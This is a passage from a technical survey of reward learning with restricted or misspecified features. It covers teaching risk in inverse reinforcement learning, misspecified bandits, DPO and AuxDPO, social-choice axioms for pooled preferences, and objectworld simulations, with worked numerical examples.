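| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.45 | 3.71 | 0 |

The bound is nearly exact in the first row but far too loose in the others, partly because the teaching risk depends only on the weights and on A, not on what is possible in the environment. In this corridor, the learner alternates between odd and even cells, so the discounted totals of cells 1, 3 and 5 add up to the same number, about 5.05, under every policy. Any policy that matches the teacher on cells 3 and 5 therefore matches on cell 1 too. Showing the learner cell 1 gives it no new information, even though doing so reduces the teaching risk from 0.77 to 0.45.

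### When the best policy looks wrong

The learner may also try to explain the demonstration with a reward that it can express. Haug and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that if the teaching risk is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every such reward. (The proposition has to exclude a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal.) If this held in general, a learner with missing features would have a warning sign, because no reward it could express would fully explain an expert's behaviour.

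The proof is geometric. The feature expectations of all policies form a region in a space with one dimension per feature, and the best policy lies at the point furthest in the direction w*. Haug and colleagues assume that the region has a smooth boundary and a nonempty interior, like a solid ball. Only one direction points straight out from each point of a smooth boundary, so each boundary point is optimal for only one set of weights, up to scale. A learner that cannot express w* therefore cannot express any weights that make the same policy optimal.

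In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the region is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, because the mixtures of policies that Abbeel and Ng use can reach any weighted average of the policies' feature expectations. Its corners come from policies that don't randomise. Each corner is the furthest point in a range of directions, so its policy is optimal for many different weights. The learner may be able to express some of these weights even if it cannot express w*.

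Both outcomes occur in the corridor. A learner that sees only cell 3 can give it a positive or a negative reward. If the reward is positive, staying near the middle is better than alternating between cells 4 and 5. If it is negative, turning left from cell 2 is better than crossing the middle. The truly best policy is suboptimal either way, as the proposition predicts. But a learner that sees cells 3 and 5 can give cell 5 a reward of 1 and cell 3 a reward of 0, which makes going right from everywhere optimal. The demonstration then looks perfect even though the teaching risk is 0.77. The proposition fails here because the corridor's region doesn't meet its assumption. The region isn't smooth, and it has no interior because it has only three dimensions in a five-dimensional space.

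In this example, the learner's simple reward leads to the right policy. But the demonstration gives no sign that the learner has the wrong rewards for cells 1, 2 and 4, which makes the missing features harder to detect. If someone blocked cell 5, the learner would have no reason to prefer cell 4 to cell 2.

A second theorem by Haug and colleagues holds for polytopes because its proof does not use the smooth boundary. Under some reward that the learner can express with weights of length 1, the policy that is best for the true reward falls short of optimal by at most D·‖A‖·ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. When the teaching risk ρ is small, an optimal demonstration therefore looks nearly optimal under at least one reward the learner can express. The bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

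### Choosing a feature to teach

Demonstrations cannot reduce the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues let the teacher give the learner new features, for example by installing a sensor on a car. They restrict the teacher to a fixed list of features because it would otherwise add the true reward itself, which would immediately reduce the risk to 0. At each step, their greedy algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds the listed feature that lowers the teaching risk the most, then lets the learner train on the demonstrations with its enlarged feature set.

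They tested the algorithm on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. In one test, a 10-by-10 grid had 25 blocks, including two with a high reward and two obstacles with a large negative reward. The learner began with five random mixtures of the block features. Over 100 runs, the algorithm usually chose one of the four high-reward or obstacle blocks as the first feature to teach.

A larger test used a 20 by 20 grid with 100 blocks, and the teacher could choose from 70 random features. TRGREEDY did significantly better than teaching features in random order. Another method, which simulated the learner's training with each candidate feature and taught the one with the best result, did slightly better than TRGREEDY. But it was much slower, and the teacher had to know which learning algorithm the learner used.

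Haug and colleagues also measured performance directly for learners with between 1 and 100 random features. Performance varied less from run to run as the teaching risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was large, so the bound was again too pessimistic. Learners with a high risk did better when γ was closer to 1, because a learner that discounts future rewards less can do well by finding a single good block, even a distant one.

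Like the teaching risk, the greedy rule ignores which differences between policies are possible in the environment, and a better rule would take them into account. In the corridor, a learner that sees cells 3 and 5 has a risk of 0.77. Teaching it cell 1 lowers the risk to 0.45, while teaching it cell 4 lowers it only to 0.71, so the rule picks cell 1. But cell 1 gives the learner no new information, while cell 4 would let it match the teacher on all five cells.

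TRGREEDY also requires a teacher who knows both exactly what the learner sees and the true weights, which people often cannot state. The results therefore show how useful a well-chosen feature can be, but not whether people can choose one.

### Small errors in every state

A feature list can also miss a small part of the reward in every state. Abbeel and Ng consider a true reward of the form w·φ(s) + e(s), where the residual e(s) is at most u in absolute value. They state that their algorithm then loses only an additional amount proportional to u, because the residuals along any path have a discounted total of at most u/(1 − γ) and can change the comparison between the expert and the robot by at most twice that. For γ = 0.9 and u = 0.01, the change is at most 0.2, on a scale where the best possible value is 10.

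A missing laptop feature does not fit this description. The learner has to give the same reward to a cell beside the laptop, whose true reward is −2, and to an empty cell, whose true reward is 0, so it is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. With u = 1, the bound is 20, which is useless when the best path is worth 4.30.

Abbeel and Ng's learner imitates an expert who has already found good behaviour, but a learner that has to search for good actions can lose much more from the same small error. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a learner that tries actions and observes their rewards. Every action has d features, and a weighted sum of these predicts every reward to within u. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

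Finding an action whose reward is within a small multiple of u of the best can require trying almost every action, by an argument adapted from Du and colleagues. Suppose that one secret action has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. In a space with many dimensions, a very large number of actions can have feature vectors of length 1 that are almost perpendicular to each other. If the weights equal the secret action's feature vector, the linear reward is 1 for that action and close to 0 for every other. A good linear approximation therefore exists whichever action is the secret one. But the learner doesn't know the right weights, and each failed attempt rules out only one action. With u = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough for this construction with a million actions, and the learner needs 500,000 attempts on average to find the secret one.

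The learner can avoid this search by accepting a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for any set of features, trying about 4d·log log d + 16 well-chosen actions is enough to find an action whose reward is within roughly 2u(1 + √(2d)) of the best. The learner picks actions that together constrain the weights in every direction, fits the weights by least squares and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The factor √(2d) arises because errors in the observed rewards can add up in the fitted weights.

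With 500 features, this takes about 3,700 attempts and guarantees a loss of no more than about 65u. For the least favourable features, guaranteeing a loss below 2u would take at least 3 million attempts. Over n rounds of repeated choices, their algorithm's total loss has a term proportional to u·n·√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This term comes from the approximation error and grows with every round.

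The average error of ordinary prediction does not show this amplification. Under mild conditions, a linear fit to n examples has an average squared error of order d/n + u², so the dimension d does not multiply u. The difference arises because an optimiser tends to pick actions whose reward the fit overestimates, as with Mirage, rather than picking at random.

### When the amplification is avoidable

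The factor √d is a worst case over all possible features, and using many features does not always produce it. Suppose each feature marks one block of a grid, as in Abbeel and Ng's experiments. Least squares then gives each block the average reward observed in it, so an error in one block does not affect the prediction for another. If some set of weights gives a reward within u of the true reward everywhere, the fitted reward is within 2u of it, whether there are 64 blocks or 16,384.

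In general, the amplification depends on how much the fitting procedure can enlarge the biggest error, a factor called the Lebesgue constant. According to Lee and colleagues, Maran and Szepesvári showed in 2025 that this constant is exactly the right measure for linear models fitted to randomly drawn data. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) extends this view to kernel methods, which predict the reward of an action from its similarity to actions already tried. For certain families of kernels and a fixed set of data, the paper replaces the square-root growth with logarithmic growth, or with a power of a logarithm when there are several inputs. The difference is large for rich models, since the square root of 10,000 is 100, while the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9. As in the grid of blocks, the improvement comes from errors staying local.

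These results assume that the error is small for every action. Developers usually know only the average error on their data, and a small average can hide a large error on rare actions. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case. Let m be the average squared error of the best reward in the hypothesis space F, N the number of ratings and R the largest possible reward. A coverage number C measures how rarely the data contain the responses that matter. If the rarest relevant response to each prompt makes up 1% of the data, C is 100. For every learning method, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

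(1/48) · ( √(C·m) + R·√(C·log₂|F|/N) )

The second term shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the first does not. In the paper's construction, all the approximation error falls on responses that make up a fraction 1/(2C) of the data. With C = 100 and m = 0.0001, the typical error is 0.01, but the error on those rare responses is 0.14. A method that optimises the reward may well choose those responses. The bound applies even to learners that are not restricted to F.

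This lower bound applies to the worst problem for a given amount of data, because the number of prompts with errors may grow with N. It is consistent with the more optimistic results for errors that are small everywhere. In 2024, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy found a regression method that prevents poor coverage from amplifying the error when the error is at most u for every response. In Lee and colleagues' construction, u is √(2C·m), so their lower bound is proportional to u and adds no further amplification.

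### Errors that leave the choice unchanged

Whether an error changes which option looks best matters more than its size. If the laptop weight is −0.5, the direct path has a value of 4.54 and the detour 4.30. A robot that ignores the laptop overestimates the direct path by 0.77 but still chooses correctly. If the weight is −2, the robot overestimates the direct path by 3.08, which is more than the path's true disadvantage of 2.07, so it chooses wrongly.

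Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, require the approximation's error for each action to be at most a fraction c of the amount by which that action falls short of the best one, with c below 1. If c = 0.1, an action that is 5 worse than the best may have an error of up to 0.5, while the reward of the best action must be exactly right. Under this condition, the approximation has the same best action as the true reward. Over T rounds, the total loss grows only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round goes to zero, which it would not do with a uniform error.

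The guarantee still depends on the number of features, because c must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. A designer also can't easily check the condition, because it refers to the best action and its true reward. The guarantee applies only to the top of the ranking, so it doesn't help once the best option becomes unavailable, as in Gleave and colleagues' example.

Whether an error is harmless can also depend on how the learner fits the reward. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an error that depends only on the prompt, which is normally harmless, misleads a learner that fits the ratings directly. Response A is better than response B by 1/8 for two equally common prompts, and the first prompt adds 3/4 to the rating of both responses. A makes up a quarter of the data for the first prompt and three quarters for the second. A's ratings therefore average 5/16 and B's average 9/16, so the learner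 ranks B above A.

The learner has two candidate rewards, neither of which depends on the prompt. The first assigns 1/8 to A and 0 to B, which is the correct difference, and the second assigns each its average rating. The second has a mean squared error of 0.105, against 0.281 for the first, so the learner selects it and picks B for both prompts. More ratings make this mistake more certain. Fitting the difference between A and B avoids it, because the extra 3/4 cancels.

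Limiting optimisation can reduce the harm from errors that do affect the choice. Developers who fine-tune language models on a learned reward often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a number η. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(η·r), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for this setting that include an explicit term for the approximation error, but its algorithm must be given the size of that error in advance.

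The penalty helps by limiting how much errors in the learned reward can change the best policy. If the learned reward is wrong by at most u for every response, the formula for the best policy implies that optimising the learned reward instead of the true one multiplies or divides the probability of any response by at most exp(2ηu). The loss in the penalised objective is at most ηu²/2. For u = 0.1 and η = 1, this is 0.005, whereas a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned reward can lose up to 0.2. The advantage shrinks as η grows and the penalty weakens, and for u = 0.1 the two bounds are equal at η = 40.

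## Theory: how a restricted reward class distorts rankings learned from comparisons

Comparisons show which options people rank higher, but a short list of features limits the rankings that a reward can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example. Three responses from a language model have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward multiplies this value by one weight, so it ranks the responses in ascending or descending order. No weight produces the other four possible rankings, which put the middle response first or last.

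A linear reward with more features can produce more rankings. With d features, it can put d + 1 responses in any order if their feature vectors are affinely independent, but as more responses are added, the share of all orderings it can produce falls quickly. With two features, each pair of responses swaps places twice as the weight vector turns through a full circle, and each swap gives a new ranking. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the reward can produce only 90 of their 3,628,800 orderings.

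### The nearest reward in the class

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r*, and the learner uses maximum likelihood. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited data the learner ends up with the reward r in its hypothesis space that minimises

Σ n_ij · KL( P_ij(r*) ‖ P_ij(r) )

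where n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, and P_ij(r) is the probability of preferring i to j under reward r. The proof is short. For each pair, the average negative log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the two probabilities plus the entropy of people's choices, which does not depend on r.

Maximum likelihood therefore projects the true reward onto the hypothesis space, and the counts n_ij affect which reward in that space is nearest. If the true reward is realizable, all the divergences can be zero at once, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and maximum likelihood gives more weight to the pairs compared most often.

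### Direct preference optimization

Gopalan and colleagues study this effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Read backwards, that formula assigns a reward to every policy π:

r(y) = (1/η) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

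up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO adjusts the model's parameters until this implicit reward fits the comparisons. The hypothesis space therefore contains only the rewards that some setting of the parameters can express. Close to the reference model, these are approximately linear rewards with one feature per parameter, namely the rate at which the parameter changes the log-probability of each response. A language model has billions of parameters, but far more possible responses, so the true reward is usually not realizable.

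Their example has three responses with true rewards (2, 3, 1) and a model with a single parameter. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability. Raising the parameter makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so the model can only express rewards of the form (α, −α, 0), where α is any number. Response 3 is always in the middle, so no α produces the true ranking of response 2 first, response 1 second and response 3 last.

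If the data compare only responses 1 and 3, the learner matches their true difference of 1 by setting α = 1. If the data compare only responses 1 and 2, it matches their true difference of −1 by setting α = −0.5. The last row of the table follows from minimising the weighted sum with equal counts.

| Pairs compared | α | Learned rewards | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1, 3, 2 |
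| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | (−2, 2, 0) | 2, 3, 1 |
| All three equally | −0.43 | (−0.43, 0.43, 0) | 2, 3, 1 |

In the first row, the learned reward ranks the best response last. It still predicts exactly the right probability, 73%, for the only pair in the data, so testing it on held-out comparisons of that pair would not reveal the error. With η = 1, the trained model picks response 1 with probability 67% and response 2 with probability 9%. Training lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.85.

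The reversal can also occur when the data include the other two pairs. If those pairs appear equally often, α becomes positive once there are about 3.6 times as many comparisons of 1 and 3 as of either other pair.

### AuxDPO

A developer could instead train an accurate reward model first and then look for the best policy the language model can express. In the example, this corresponds to α = −0.5 when η is small. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to reach the same policy without a reward model. During training, it adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response, subject to the condition

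Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Offsets that meet this condition don't change which policy is best, as long as the policy stays close to the reference model. They can therefore absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express.

In the example, the condition requires the offsets for responses 1 and 2 to be equal. With α = −0.5 and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, the total is exactly (2, 3, 1). This fits all three comparisons perfectly, so how often each one appears no longer matters. But AuxDPO still needs the right comparisons, because if the data compare only responses 1 and 3, the offsets can fit them with any value of α.

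Enforcing the condition over all the data is too computationally demanding for real language models, so the method applies it as a penalty within each training batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the better response a higher score. AuxDPO outperformed ordinary DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest gains came when they trained on one dataset, UltraFeedback, and tested on another. With this training data, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 14% relative to the untrained model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

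They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, which measures knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO, a smaller gap.

If misspecification causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when the model can express the fewest rewards. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO had a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits this explanation. The result isn't conclusive, because nobody knows the true reward behind these datasets, and AuxDPO adds two variables per training example that could help for other reasons.

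### People who disagree

In the DPO example, a single reward generated all the comparisons. In practice, developers pool comparisons from many people with different preferences, so there may be no single true reward to find. This causes distortions even with an unrestricted reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in that case. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, it ranks them by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count.

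In the proof, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's reward to zero makes the response's average predicted chance of winning equal its actual win rate. The predicted average rises with the response's reward, so responses that win more often get higher rewards. The mathematics goes back to Zermelo in the 1920s. In 2024, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to language models in a paper on hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

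The identity of the person choosing is a common kind of hidden context. Suppose 60% of people value response X 3 points more than Y, while the other 40% value Y 10 points more than X. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the larger group pick X 95% of the time, and people in the smaller group almost never do. Overall, X wins 57% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.29 higher than Y's. Averaged over everyone, however, Y is worth 2.2 points more. If the features included the person's group, the learner could recover each group's difference between X and Y (3 and −10) and average them.

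The Borda count can also contradict a majority. In the example below, 60% of people judge responses only by helpfulness and 40% only by harmlessness. Scores are relative to response A, and each pair is compared equally often.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| C | 1 | −2 | 53% |
| D | 4 | −5 | 60% |

Everyone prefers B to A, and 60% of people prefer both C and D to B. An unrestricted reward still ranks B above C and equal to D, because B wins every comparison with A.

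Changing the mix of responses can alter this ranking even if people's preferences stay the same. With three near-copies of A in the data instead of one, B would win 76% of its comparisons and rank first, while D would still win 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

Developers often replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting. An unrestricted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, as in the Copeland rule. In this example, the ranking is D, C, B, A, which agrees with the majority on every pair. With an unrestricted reward, the disagreement with the majority therefore comes from how the learner pools people's choices, not from missing features of the responses.

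### Reversing a unanimous preference

An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit never reverses a preference that everyone shares, but a linear one can. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this in a setting that they call linear social choice. Each response has a known list of features, and each person ranks the responses by a linear reward of their own. The learner has to combine these rankings into one linear reward. Ge and colleagues test the result against two conditions:

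- **Unanimity (Pareto optimality):** if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some linear reward can produce it, the learner must return that ranking.

They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both conditions, and so can minimising any other loss from a broad class of convex functions. The result holds even though every individual's preferences are linear and the learner sees everyone's full ranking. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say that it can be corrected.)

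Ge and colleagues use six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the number to four, and responses A to D follow its construction. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, which are exactly the features people care about. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives weights of about −0.10 to helpfulness and −0.18 to harmlessness. The rewards are 0.51 for D, 0.26 for C, 0 for A and −0.006 for B, so A ranks above B even though everyone prefers B to A.

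Both weights are negative because the learner fits the sizes of the disputed gaps as well as their order. Every disputed pair has the same 60% majority. If A and B were identical, an unrestricted fit would put C 0.30 and D 0.51 above them, so D's lead would be less than twice C's. A reward based only on helpfulness makes D's lead four times C's. Two negative weights together bring the ratio much closer to the unrestricted fit's ratio. They also put A and B in the wrong order, but A and B are so similar that this mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

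The same mistake has much larger effects on new responses. A response that scored 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness would be better than A by every person's standard. But its reward would be about −1.4, lower than that of any response in the data, so a policy trained on this reward would avoid it.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute such reversals to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, a large reward difference in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights from growing large. Under this limit, comparisons between very different responses influence the weights more than comparisons between similar ones, and comparisons that recur in the data also have more influence.

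An explicit cap on the weights can have the same effect with only one person. In their example, the person cares mostly about the second of two features, but responses differ most in the first. The learner puts nearly all of the permitted weight on the first feature and ranks a pair of similar responses in the wrong order.

### More flexible rewards

Even when the learner can fit a more flexible function of the same two features, the best fit can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen for polynomials of any fixed degree. Their construction uses three people, two of whom have the same preferences, and enough responses to force the best polynomial to be a weighted sum of the two features with both weights negative. For degree k, this takes k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10.

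They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their construction uses 27 responses for a layer with two units, 1,683 for ten units and about 1.5 million for a hundred, though smaller examples may exist. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers.

This agrees with the unrestricted case. For any fixed set of distinct responses, a sufficiently flexible function can give each one its own reward, which restores unanimity. But for a function of any fixed size, it is always possible to construct a larger set of responses on which unanimity fails. The theorems do not show how often this happens with ordinary data. The constructions are unusual, since people disagree about every pair except one, and the two responses in that pair are almost identical.

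### Better-spread comparisons

Changing the comparisons can restore unanimity even for a linear reward. When individual rewards are linear, a person's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors. The length of the difference affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds for every pair, including pairs not in the data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all the differences have the same length, and at least two people have different preferences. The loss must also meet mild conditions, which the Bradley-Terry loss does.

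The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which makes each person's contribution to the loss depend only on the angle between the learned weight vector and the person's own, if the learned vector's length is fixed. A smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the learned vector contradicts a direction of improvement that everyone agrees on. Turning it towards that direction by the right amount, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every person's vector and so lowers everyone's loss. The original vector therefore could not have been the best fit.

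Evenly spread directions can still lead to a violation if the lengths of the differences vary with direction, as Hollender and Kraiczy show in an example with two features. Unequal lengths are easy to fix during training by scaling every difference to length 1. In the example with responses A to D, this alone puts B back above A, because the comparison between them then counts for more.

Covering all directions evenly is harder, because developers may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, and a language model's features can have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough in practice.

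Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. With two groups, it would require the learner to adopt one group's weights completely at 51% support and switch completely to the other group's weights if that support fell to 49%, when a compromise might be better.

### Changing the fitting rule

A developer can also keep the features and the data but replace the loss. Ge and colleagues prove that counting only the majority's choice for each pair gives pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear method that uses only this information sometimes violates unanimity. Their own method fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This method satisfies both conditions if each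 person's own ranking is one that a linear reward could produce.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. They give each response c in the data an individual correction, which they call slack:

r(c) = w·φ(c) + ε_c

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. For the three responses at 0, 1 and 2, with a weight of 1, adding a slack of 1.001 to the middle response raises its reward to 2.001 and puts it first. The method uses linear programming to find the smallest total slack that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, it drops some of them.

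New responses have no slack, so only the linear part of the reward is useful after training. A second version of the method therefore also penalises pairs that the linear part gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a public issue. They sampled 500 groups, giving 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features from a language model. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, and the new method reversed 1.39%.

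They measured these rates on the same rankings that they used for fitting, so the results do not show how well the method predicts new preferences. The advantage also depends on having many features, as their tests with fewer features show:

| Features | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | All reversals, slack method | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
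| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With 150 features, the slack method is only about two points better overall, and it reverses more unanimous preferences than the Bradley-Terry fit. It did so in five of the eight tests with reduced features. Part of the difference at 768 features may also arise because Nasipuri and colleagues limited the optimiser to 100 iterations for the Bradley-Terry fit.

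### Missing distinctions and inconsistent preferences

A poor fit to pooled comparisons can have two causes: the features may not distinguish the responses, or people's combined choices may not fit any single reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the loss separates exactly into these two parts. They compare a learned reward with an ideal predictor that knows how often people prefer each response to each other one. The excess loss is

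embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss measures how much information is lost when different responses have the same feature values. The agreement cost measures how far the learned reward is from the preferences that the features preserve. Part of this cost can be unavoidable, because a single reward cannot represent cyclic preferences.

Three people who rank the responses (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) produce such a cycle. Two thirds of them prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Dong and colleagues compare two sets of features for this case. If a single yes-or-no feature gives responses 1 and 3 the same value, the preferences expressed in terms of that feature are all 50-50. A constant reward fits these perfectly, so the excess loss is all embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, there is no embedding loss,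 but the best reward is still constant. The excess loss is 0.038 in both cases, so adding a feature moves it from embedding loss to the other part without reducing it.

Dong and colleagues argue more generally that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles, so an intermediate number of features may work best. They often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number in synthetic data and three real datasets. Such an optimum must come from limited data, limits on the reward function or the way it is trained, rather than the features alone. With unlimited data and an unrestricted function of the features, adding a feature never raises the lowest achievable loss, because the function can ignore it.

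Adding features that identify the person does help with the cycle. Each of the three people has a consistent ranking, so one reward function can then reproduce all three. Developers would still have to decide how to combine the rankings when a model can give only one response.

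## Simulations: fixed features against features the algorithm builds

In a simulation, researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can calculate how much reward a learner loses when its features are poor. Most of these experiments report this loss, known as regret, under the name "expected value difference".

### A grid on which linear rewards fail

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced a common test called objectworld. It is a 32-by-32 grid with objects in random cells, and each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay still, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a random direction instead. The true reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that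 meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else.

The learner's features are the distances from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. With two colours there are four distances, and the two for inner colours are irrelevant. In a second version, the learner gets 128 yes-or-no features, which record whether each distance is below 1, below 2 and so on up to 32.

Four cells are enough to show that no linear reward fits. Suppose they differ only in their distances to the two outer colours, and that their rewards are 1, −1 and 0.

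| Cell | Distance to colour 1 | Distance to colour 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Going from D to B changes only the distance to colour 1, and so does going from C to A, so a weighted sum must change by the same amount in both cases. If it correctly ranks B below D, it also ranks A below C, even though A is the best of the four cells. Every weighted sum is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of these cells. The yes-or-no features do not help, because each depends on only one distance.

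One extra feature solves the problem. Let φ₁ be 1 within 3 cells of colour 1, and let φ₂ be 1 in cells that are also within 2 cells of colour 2. The reward −φ₁ + 2φ₂ is then correct everywhere. But a designer who doesn't know which combination matters would have to supply many candidates, since 128 yes-or-no features form 8,128 pairs.

### Combining simple features

The same researchers had already written FIRL, an algorithm that builds such combinations. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes how it starts from a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and". FIRL alternates between two steps. It first looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal and stays close to a weighted sum of the current features. It then fits a regression tree, which sorts states by a series of yes-or-no questions,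 splitting regions where the current features are too coarse. Each branch of the tree is a logical combination of simple features.

FIRL was tested on a simulated highway. One of the driving styles, "lawful", was fast but avoided speeding in the right lane, so its reward depended on speed and lane together. The linear baselines were Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for weights that make the demonstrated path better than the alternatives by a margin. A third baseline, MMPBoost, adds new features to MMP by training classifiers.

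| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

FIRL predicted actions only four points better than MMP, but the MMP policy drove at less than half the expert's speed. Predictive accuracy alone would not have shown most of this difference. Average speed can also mislead, because MMPBoost with a speed feature matched the expert's average exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane.

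Levine and colleagues attribute the failure of MMP and MMPBoost to the many irrelevant features on the list. The table therefore doesn't isolate how much a linear reward hurts performance, since the baselines also had trouble selecting features.

Later methods continued to generate candidate features. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), also use logical combinations of predefined features, but find them by Bayesian inference. For continuous states, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), use polynomials as candidates and select a subset. For example, if x is a car's speed, a learner that matches the expert's averages of x and x² matches the mean and variance of the speed.

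### Gaussian-process IRL

Gaussian-process IRL (GPIRL), the method for which Levine and colleagues built objectworld, does not construct a list of combinations. It assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and learns which features matter for similarity. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states with feature vectors x and y are correlated:

k(x, y) = β · exp( −½ Σ Λ_j (x_j − y_j)² )

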